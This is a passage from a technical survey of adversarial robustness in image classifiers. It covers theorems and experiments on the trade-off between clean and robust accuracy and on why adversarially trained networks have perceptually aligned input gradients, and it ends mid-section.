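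An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06, twice η, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to about 0.13%. The weak features are non-robust because they predict the label on clean data, but a small change reverses their correlation with it. The same budget can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. The combination of all the features that works best on clean data is 99.95% accurate there, but only about 0.6% accurate under this attack.

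Their Theorem 2.1 shows that no cleverer classifier can avoid the problem. If δ now stands for the clean error, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta\qquad\text{whenever }\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$$

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves it.

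The proof relies on the attack giving the weak features of one class the same distribution as those of the other. Inputs whose strong feature is +1 but whose weak features look like class −1 can then arise in two ways. Clean inputs labelled −1 look like this when their strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. Attacked inputs labelled +1 look like this when their strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. Inputs from the two cases follow the same distribution, so the classifier outputs +1 for the same fraction of each. That output is correct for the attacked inputs and wrong for the clean ones. Since the attacked case is 19 times as common, each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

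This argument holds for any classifier and any amount of training data, but it depends on the budget. At ε = 0.01, the classifier that averages the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time. A second theorem covers training a linear classifier on this task with slightly stronger weak features. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

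### Clean error and boundary error

The identity that Zhang and colleagues used for TRADES applies to this task too:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Here R_rob is the robust error, R_nat is the clean error, and R_bdy is the boundary error, which comes from correctly classified inputs that lie too close to the decision boundary. For the averaging classifier above, the robust error of 99.865% consists of 0.135% clean error and 99.73% boundary error. For the classifier that uses only the strong feature, the robust error is 5%, all of it clean error.

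Their own example shows that a trade-off can also arise when no feature is ever misleading. Points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50%, which is the lowest possible robust error.

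TRADES replaces both error terms with smooth upper bounds that a computer can minimise. In the stripe example, its solution approaches the perfect clean classifier as the weight on the second term goes to zero, and the constant answer as that weight grows. Whether both errors can be zero at once depends on the data. The identity does not rule it out, so it does not explain why real networks lose accuracy.

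### Robust learning can need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a task in which one classifier can be both accurate and robust, but learning to be robust takes more examples. Each class is a round cloud of normally distributed points, and the two clouds have opposite centres. One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Robustness to an ℓ∞ budget of ε takes about ε²√d examples, where d is now the number of input values. They proved that no learning algorithm can achieve this robustness with far fewer examples.

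Suppose an input has 10,000 values, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner can use a single example as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is then mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 values, and clean accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker can shift each value by up to ε = 0.25 in the direction that its weight makes harmful, so the effects of the noise add up instead of cancelling, and robust accuracy is only about 50%. If the learner averages four examples, the noise in the weights halves and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%.

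The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data and classifier. In a second task, every input value is +1 or −1, like the black and white pixels of handwritten digits. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 removes any small alteration, so it needs no more examples than standard learning. This may be why networks became robust on digits long before photographs.

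These theorems explain why robust accuracy can be low when clean accuracy is high. They don't explain why adversarial training would reduce clean accuracy.

### How correct extra data can raise clean error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed how training on altered inputs can reduce clean accuracy even when those inputs are correctly labeled and a perfect robust model exists. They used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs.

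Suppose that the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with a correct output of 2. Many sets of weights fit this point, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, 2), which gets only the first weight wrong. If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct output of 1, the shortest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 2). This halves the error in the first weight but makes the second, which was right, wrong by 0.5. If the first two input coordinates vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared prediction error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

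The added point was correct, but there were too few points to determine all the weights, and preferring short weights led to a poor choice among those that fit. Something similar may happen in a network with more parameters than its training images can determine. Adversarial training constrains the network's behaviour near those images, possibly making its behaviour elsewhere worse.

In this account, the loss of accuracy disappears once the data determine every weight. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust networks shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that robust networks fall behind standard ones as data increase. Both findings can be true, because a concurrent analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, found that with small perturbations the gap first widens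 and then closes. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so no experiment on it can show that the gap reaches zero.

Their remedy is robust self-training. A standard model labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second model trains adversarially on those and the original images. For linear regression, they proved that this never increases clean error and makes robust error equal to clean error. With 500,000 unlabelled images, robust self-training reached 91.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% for ordinary adversarial training. A standard network given the same images reached 96.4%, leaving a gap of 4.6 points, more than half of the original 7.9-point loss.

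### The separation argument

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off isn't inherent in image classification. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. If the smallest of these distances is more than twice the budget, no image is within the budget of two training images from different classes.

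| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as dogs and birds. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, two of them duplicates with conflicting labels and one very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few duplicates and noisy images. Distances between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger than those in the table.

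Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect robust classifier exists for any separated classes. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If members of different classes are always at least 0.212 apart, as in the CIFAR-10 sample, an image altered by 0.031 is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier's answer can't change. They pointed out that the classes in the task of Tsipras and colleagues aren't separated, because normal distributions have no outer limit and the two classes overlap. They also noted that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues needs a budget of at least 2η, whereas usual budgets are much smaller than the distances between image classes.

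The weak point is the step from a sample to the distribution behind it, as the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows. If 50,000 examples were drawn from that task with the numbers used above, even the closest pair with different labels would be more than 4 apart, because two random points with 10,000 noisy features almost always differ greatly in at least one of them. That distance is over 30 times the required 0.12, so the sample would pass the separation test more easily than any dataset in the table. Yet by Theorem 2.1, no classifier for this task is both highly accurate and robust.

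A large ℓ∞ distance between sampled images is therefore weak evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists for new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible members of a class, while they measured only the images they had. They argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. But the artificial task has a severe trade-off even though close pairs are also absent from any realistic sample.

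Direct calculations of the best possible robust error have the same limitation. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) developed one in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Yang and colleagues report that such calculations give zero error on standard datasets at the usual perturbation budgets. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the calculation to more than two classes and also finds a large gap between current robust classifiers and the optimum. That optimum applies to a fixed set of images, whose labels a classifier could memorise.

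Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists, since small alterations rarely change what people see in a photograph. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks also use patterns that people ignore. People may resemble the robust classifier that uses only the strong feature and is right only 95% of the time.

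### Small budgets and unlimited data

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, by Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), gives a more favourable result for small budgets. They compare the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. For two classes with suitably smooth distributions, and with no restriction on the form of the classifier, the distance between the two decision boundaries is at most a constant multiple of ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of √ε if it has corners. The two classifiers therefore disagree only in a strip along the boundary, which narrows as the budget shrinks.

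Tsipras and colleagues proved their trade-off for every classifier (Theorem 2.1), although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The two papers' results are compatible because they concern different perturbation budgets. Morris and colleagues fix the data and let the budget shrink, and their result includes a multiplier that depends on the data. Theorem 2.1 requires a budget large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's. Neither result establishes whether a budget of 8/255 is small or large in this sense for photographs.

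The finite-data version is much less encouraging, because the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of input values, d. Even the paper's most optimistic estimate is roughly 1/ε^d examples, which for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is a number with more than 4,600 digits.

Unlimited data do not always remove the loss either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. Outside one special case, adversarial training with any budget above zero lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many examples. This amount may depend on the budget, so it could be very small for small budgets.

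### Finding a robust classifier that exists

Even if the separation argument is right about photographs, training may not find the robust classifier. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. They attributed the gap to current training methods and tried adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With TRADES at its strongest setting, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy by 0.2 points.

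Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) offered a less hopeful explanation in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. A network needs at most roughly N × d weights to resist attacks on N separated training images with d input values each. But it may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with d to resist attacks on new images, even when a flat boundary separates the classes and the allowed changes to each image are tiny. If the images vary in only k independent ways, the required size grows exponentially with k instead, which is much smaller but may still be very large. These are worst cases, and photographs may well be easier, since current networks achieve considerable robustness on them.

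Results from 2026 suggest that the number of examples need not be the main obstacle. They use the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of classifiers by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proved that if a class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows only in proportion to the VC dimension, as it does for ordinary learning in the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved this independently in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* and extended it to classes with no perfectly robust classifier.

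This result is consistent with that of Schmidt and colleagues because it compares worst cases over all possible data. In the worst case, a linear classifier with 10,000 input values needs roughly a million examples to reach an error of 1%, with or without an attacker. In an easy task, where one example is enough for clean accuracy, robustness can still require many times more.

Both proofs train many robust classifiers on random samples of the data and take a majority vote. A single classifier that minimises the error on attacked training data, which is what adversarial training tries to do, can fail even for very simple classes of classifiers. It may have a small weak spot near each new input, which is all an attacker needs. When many classifiers vote, their weak spots tend to lie in different places, so no single alteration fools most of them. Montasser also proved that the number of classifiers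 required can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Nobody has yet shown that such voting helps large image networks.

These theorems and the result of Li and colleagues make network size central to the dispute. If a network of manageable size could classify photographs robustly and accurately, a moderate amount of data would in principle be enough to learn such a classifier. But Li and colleagues show that separation alone does not guarantee that such a network exists.

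Other recent theorems connect robustness with network size. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) studied two-layer networks with m neurons that fit n noisy labels. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the output of such a network must change somewhere at a rate of at least about √(n/m) relative to the input, so halving this minimum takes four times as many neurons. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) finds that a classifier needs on the order of n × d parameters to fit n training images with d input values each and also give stable, confident answers. That is about 150 million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and about 190 billion for ImageNet at the usual resolution. These figures are rough, because the theorems leave out constant factors and images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel counts suggest. They fit the benchmark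 finding that larger networks lose less clean accuracy when they become robust.

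## Mathematical explanations of why input gradients change

In the same paper as their accuracy theorem, Tsipras and colleagues plotted the input gradients of the loss for standard and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They processed the gradients only by clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest for display. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed the edges of the object in the picture. Later papers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Before this work, researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get anything recognisable from a network's gradients.

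Tsipras and colleagues offered an informal explanation for the change in gradients. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small pixel changes that don't alter what a person sees, so the network should come to depend on the parts of an image that people use. They called their experiments only exploratory, and their argument doesn't predict what the gradients should look like. Several groups have since tried to derive the form of the gradients from the mathematics of training.

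### Why a linear classifier drops weak inputs

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its input gradient is simply the list of weights. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can move every input by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε times the size of each weight:

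$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The sum of the absolute weights is their ℓ1 norm. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and an example of class +1 has one strong input with a value of 1 and a weight of 2, and twenty weak inputs, each with a value of 0.2 and a weight of 0.1.

| Inputs used | Clean margin | Reduction by the attack | Margin under attack |
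|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strong input and twenty weak ones | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The weak inputs add 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the clean margin, so standard training keeps them. An attack can use them to reduce the margin by 0.5 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.0, so adversarial training does better by setting their weights to zero. The saliency map then changes from one bright pixel and twenty faint ones to a single bright pixel. If the attack budget ε were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the reduction would be only 0.2, and adversarial training would keep the weak inputs too. If the inputs vary independently within each class, an input is worth using only when its average value, multiplied by the label, is larger than ε.

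Tsipras and colleagues saw this in a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels correlated below a certain threshold.

The result depends heavily on the norm of the attack. An ℓ2 attacker lowers the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 2.00 for the strong weight alone and 2.05 with the twenty weak ones. At ε = 0.5, using the weak inputs lets the attacker lower the margin by about 0.025 more, but those inputs add 0.4 to it, so training against ℓ2 attacks would keep them. Small weights add little to the Euclidean length because they are squared, whereas the ℓ1 norm is the same for a given amount of weight however thinly it is spread.

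### From weights to gradients

A network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance it behaves almost as if it were. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, replaced the loss around each image with its first-order approximation, the loss at the image plus δ·∇L. The worst alteration then has a simple effect:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x,y)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

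The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. Training against an ℓ∞ attack penalizes the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and training against an ℓ2 attack penalizes its ℓ2 norm. In the three-pixel example, the cat score fell by 0.27, which is the budget, 0.03, times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, 9.

Under this approximation, adversarial training is standard training plus a penalty on large input gradients. Helland and VanHoudnos argue that the standard loss places the decision boundary between the classes, that the penalty makes the network's output smooth, and that the two together are enough to produce recognisable gradients. The formula is derived mathematically, but their evidence that the two terms are enough is a set of pictures. They compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with different smoothness penalties and found that the alterations that fooled the less robust networks were also less recognisable.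 They avoid the word "interpretable" because a recognisable gradient does not necessarily explain a decision.

The linear approximation can fail at ordinary perturbation budgets, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. PGD takes several steps, so training with it controls more than the gradient at the original image.

### A theorem on sparse gradients

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned the ℓ1 argument into a theorem about networks. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which compute the max(0, ·) operation. Training minimises

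$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f)+\lambda R$$

The first term is the average loss on n clean examples. TV_ε is the average distance an attacker with budget ε can push the output towards the wrong class, divided by ε. R is half the sum of the squared weights, a weight decay term that many training programs add to keep weights small.

The theorem describes what happens as the numbers of examples and hidden units grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. With probability one, some sequence of the trained networks converges to a function f that has the lowest possible average loss over the whole data distribution. Among all the functions with that loss, f also has the smallest value of

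$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The integral is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient over the data distribution μ. The Barron semi-norm, [f]_B, is the smallest weight decay penalty among networks of this kind, including infinitely wide ones, that compute f. The constant α is the limit of λ/ε. For attacks in another norm, the dual of that norm replaces the ℓ1 norm.

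For a linear classifier this expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, a penalty that statisticians use to set weights to zero. Lunk and colleagues infer from how ℓ1 penalties usually behave that the gradients of networks should also be sparse, with most entries near zero. The theorem identifies the quantity that the limiting function minimises but does not prove this sparsity.

The assumptions are strong. Weight decay must shrink in proportion to the budget ε, which must shrink slowly enough that log^{3/2}(n)/(ε√n) goes to zero. Lunk and colleagues suggest ε = n^(−1/3) as one permitted choice. With a million examples, this gives a reasonable budget of 0.01, but the expression that should go to zero is still about 5, so any real dataset is far from the limit. The objective is also a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for special losses.

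A more serious limitation is that the gradient term can only break ties between functions that have the lowest loss. With the absolute error, |f(x) − y|, ties arise wherever the two classes are equally likely. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, allows no ties because it is strictly convex, so the average of two tied functions would have a lower loss than either. The gradient term therefore has no influence on the limit for these classifiers. It can still affect networks trained with ordinary budgets and finite data, but the evidence for this is experimental.

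Lunk and colleagues first tested a two-dimensional dataset with a central square in which both labels are equally likely. Standard training produced a tangled decision boundary through the square. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one nonzero entry. Training against ℓ2 attacks also produced a simple boundary, but it was roughly diagonal.

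They then measured the gradients of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five training runs per setting, and of published ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. As the ℓ∞ budget rose, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell and more of its entries lay below fixed thresholds. Both would also happen if the whole gradient simply shrank, so they used a measure that ignores scale as well. The Hoyer sparsity of a gradient g with d entries is

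$$H(g)=\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

It is 1 when a single entry is nonzero and 0 when all entries have the same size. In the linear example, it rises from 0.73 to 1 when training drops the twenty weak inputs.

Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, training against ℓ2 attacks also lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, but Hoyer sparsity didn't rise, and it fell at larger budgets. Stronger weight decay alone made very little difference. These results are good evidence for the dual-norm explanation, because changing only the norm of the attack removed the increase in sparsity that the explanation predicts for ℓ∞.

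Adversarial training can make input gradients only modestly sparser. In two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships, the gradients' Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 with standard training and 0.20 with adversarial training. A list of 3,072 independent draws from a normal distribution would have a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21. The adversarially trained networks' gradients were therefore less evenly spread than those of the standard networks, but hardly concentrated on a few pixels. In the ImageNet networks, most gradient entries were close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

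Sparsity also can't fully explain why gradients look like objects, because it concerns how many pixels stand out, not which ones. Tsipras and colleagues found that large alterations made to fool networks trained against ℓ2 attacks also resembled objects of another class, although the theory predicts no sparsity for those networks.

### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain why the gradient resembles the image. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, the smallest ℓ2 alteration that changes the answer has length

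$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. Take an image of two pixels, x = (3, 4), which has length 5. With weights (1, −1) the boundary is only 0.71 away. With weights (1, 0) it is 3 away, and with weights (3, 4) it is 5 away, the farthest possible. In the last case the gradient is a copy of the image.

Etmann and colleagues define the alignment of any network in the same way, with its input gradient in place of w, so alignment equals robustness for this linear classifier. They proved a similar equality for ReLU networks without biases, the constants that each layer adds to its sums. This equality uses the gradient of the difference between the scores of the top class and its closest rival, and it measures robustness as a distance calculated as if the network were linear around the image. For networks with biases,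 robustness is at most the alignment plus an error term. A robust network must then have a large alignment or a large error term, but the bound doesn't determine which.

They tested this on 16 digit classifiers and several versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, all made robust by a penalty on the input gradient. They used 1,000 images for each network. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary also had a larger median alignment. On digits, alignment rose and then levelled off.

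The relation was much weaker for individual images. Within a digit classifier, images farther from the boundary had better-aligned gradients, but ImageNet networks showed no visible correlation. In those networks, the product of image and gradient was negative about as often as it was positive, so a gradient was as likely to match the image's negative as the image itself. Etmann and colleagues suggest that large networks are too far from linear for the rule to hold for each image, and that the penalty made them more linear. In line with this, the alignment term's share of the upper bound rose from under 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the ImageNet networks became more robust.

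They point out that their measure has some odd properties. It depends on how the image file represents colours, and black regions of a digit contribute nothing to the product even if the network relies on their being empty. It also gives the highest score to a gradient that copies the whole photograph, including the background, which isn't what people usually want from a saliency map.

### Two overlapping clouds

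Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, compared the gradient with the difference between classes instead of with a single image. They modelled the two classes as normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. The best classifier predicts the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to inputs that vary little, even if the classes barely differ in them.

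Under training against ℓ2 attacks, the learner still finds the correct means, but it learns a different covariance:

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

I is the identity matrix. The quantity 1/λ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack budget, at least while the budget is small. Adversarial training therefore acts as if every input were noisier than it is, which matters most for the inputs with the least noise.

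Suppose the first input has a mean of ±1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The second input predicts better because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while the first input's is only one. The second input is also far easier to attack, because a shift of 0.4 turns one class's values into the other's. The table applies the formula to this case.

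| 1/λ | Learned variances | Direction of the gradient | Angle to the line between the means | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 1.00 and 0.01 | (1, 20) | 76° | 98.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.19 and 0.14 | (1, 1.74) | 49° | 90.8 |
| 1 | 2.62 and 1.11 | (1, 0.47) | 14° | 86.3 |

Accuracy falls and the gradient turns towards the line joining the two class means because the classifier stops using an input that is predictive but fragile. For photographs, the corresponding direction would run from the average image of one class to the average image of the other, which a person could recognise.

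Ilyas and colleagues proved the covariance formula for a slightly relaxed version of the problem. They also proved that the robust gradient's worst-case angle with the line between the means, over all positions of the means, is smaller than the standard gradient's.

The Gaussian model and the linear ℓ1 argument can explain why robust training makes some inputs matter less. But a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so neither can explain why a robust network's gradient traces the particular object in each photograph.

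### Changes that leave the set of natural images

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes an explanation that allows the gradient to differ between images. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all arrangements. From any photograph, a few directions lead along the surface to other plausible images, and many more lead away from it. A network is off-manifold robust if noise that pushes an image off the surface changes the network's output less than noise that moves the image along it.

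Their Theorem 1 connects this property with the gradient. For very small random noise, the share of the squared change in output that comes from off-manifold noise equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold:

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

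If the gradient is (3, 1) and the manifold runs along the first axis, both shares are 1/10. The proof needs only a first-order expansion, because small noise changes the output by approximately its dot product with the gradient. The theorem is close to a restatement. It proves that off-manifold robustness and gradients along the manifold occur together, but not that adversarial training produces either.

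Theorem 2 concerns the Bayes classifier. Srinivas and colleagues split the pixels of each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. For cats and dogs photographed against varied backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the gradient of the best classifier for class i:

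$$\nabla_x\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j)$$

On background pixels, the gradient of log p(x | j) is the same for every class. The probabilities p(j | x) add up to one, so the average of these gradients weighted by those probabilities equals the gradient for any single class. The gradient of log p(j | x) is the difference between the two, so it is zero on the background and nonzero only on the animal, and it depends on where the animal is in each image.

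Srinivas and colleagues need two further hypotheses to apply this to trained networks. The first is that gradients look aligned to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold, the surface formed by the label-relevant parts of images. The second is that robust networks are off-manifold robust with respect to that surface.

They give a plausible argument for the second claim. A gradient penalty penalizes sensitivity equally in all directions, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the training images apart. There are no training images to fit off the manifold, so the network can become less sensitive there without raising its clean loss. The argument also implies that a strong enough penalty will start to reduce the useful sensitivity, which will lower accuracy.

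### Measuring alignment and the three regimes

To test these claims, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to describe each CIFAR-10 image with 128 numbers. They used the directions in which its reconstruction can move as the manifold directions around an image. They then added random noise of a fixed size along or off the manifold and measured how much a ResNet-18's output changed.

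Earlier researchers had judged alignment by eye. Srinivas and colleagues compared each input gradient with the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of an image and points towards more probable versions of it. They estimated the score with a diffusion model and measured its similarity to the input gradient with LPIPS, a program that compares pictures using the activations of AlexNet. AlexNet is an older image network whose similarity ratings agree well with people's.

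They trained networks with gradient penalties, with random noise on the images, and against ℓ2 attacks, each at many strengths. All three methods gave the same sequence.

| Regime | Sensitivity to noise | Clean accuracy | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher off the manifold than on it | High | Look like noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower off the manifold than on it | Still fairly high | Most similar to the score |
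| Excessive robustness | Low in both directions | Falls steeply | Less similar to the score again |

From the first regime to the second, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity on it hardly changed. In the third, sensitivity on the manifold fell along with accuracy, as the argument implies. The similarity between gradients and scores also rose and then fell on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, the group used published robust networks, and similarity rose with the budget across the whole range available.

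Making a network more robust therefore doesn't always make its gradients look better. Any comparison of robust and standard saliency maps depends on the budget, and training with a very large budget may worsen both the maps and the accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 measurements are better evidence for off-manifold robustness in general than for the claim about the signal, because the autoencoder estimates the manifold of whole images, including their backgrounds. To separate signal from distractor, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter A above or below each handwritten digit. The letter carried no information about the label. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust ResNet-18.

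Photographs rarely divide neatly into signal and distractor. Srinivas and colleagues note that in a dataset with many varied classes, the background often gives clues to the label, so there may be no distractor. The best ImageNet classifier might use water to recognise a ship, and its gradient would then cover the water too. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't explain why a robust ImageNet network would highlight the ship alone.

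The measure of alignment is also indirect. It uses the diffusion model's score in place of the gradient of the Bayes classifier, which cannot be computed. Before running the comparison, the group chose the noise level at which the score looked best. A high rating means that a gradient resembles what another model has learned about likely images, which probably tracks what people see but does not measure it.

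### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

If smoothness or off-manifold robustness is the cause, other ways of achieving it should also give aligned gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez found evidence of this before Tsipras and colleagues published theirs. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), they added a penalty on the input gradient to standard training. The resulting networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks, and their gradients were easier to interpret as reasons for a prediction. Volunteers also rated the mistakes that attacks caused in these networks as more legitimate, meaning that the altered image looked somewhat like the wrong class. A later thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), states the underlying hypothesis that smooth gradients with fewer extreme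 values help both people and robustness.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image and comes with a mathematical guarantee against small ℓ2 alterations. They altered photographs by following the gradient of a smoothed ResNet-50, trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, towards a chosen class. The ℓ2 limit was 40, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 26 on a scale of 0 to 255. The photographs came to resemble the chosen class, as they do with an adversarially trained network, whereas with a standard network they only became grainy.

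More noise gave more coherent pictures. The changes tended to form a single object at the highest noise level and scattered bits of the object over the image at the lowest. Kaur and colleagues judged the results by eye and did not establish the cause. The averaging itself may explain part of the effect, since averaging a standard network's gradients over noisy copies of an image also makes its saliency maps clearer.

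The effect also appears with images of faces. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined the gradients of face classifiers during attacks that try to reconstruct a person's face from the classifier. The gradients of adversarially trained classifiers traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face, for different people and at different stages of the attack.

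### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual experiment. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without using any altered images, and then measured their robustness. Their loss is

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_xf_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big)$$

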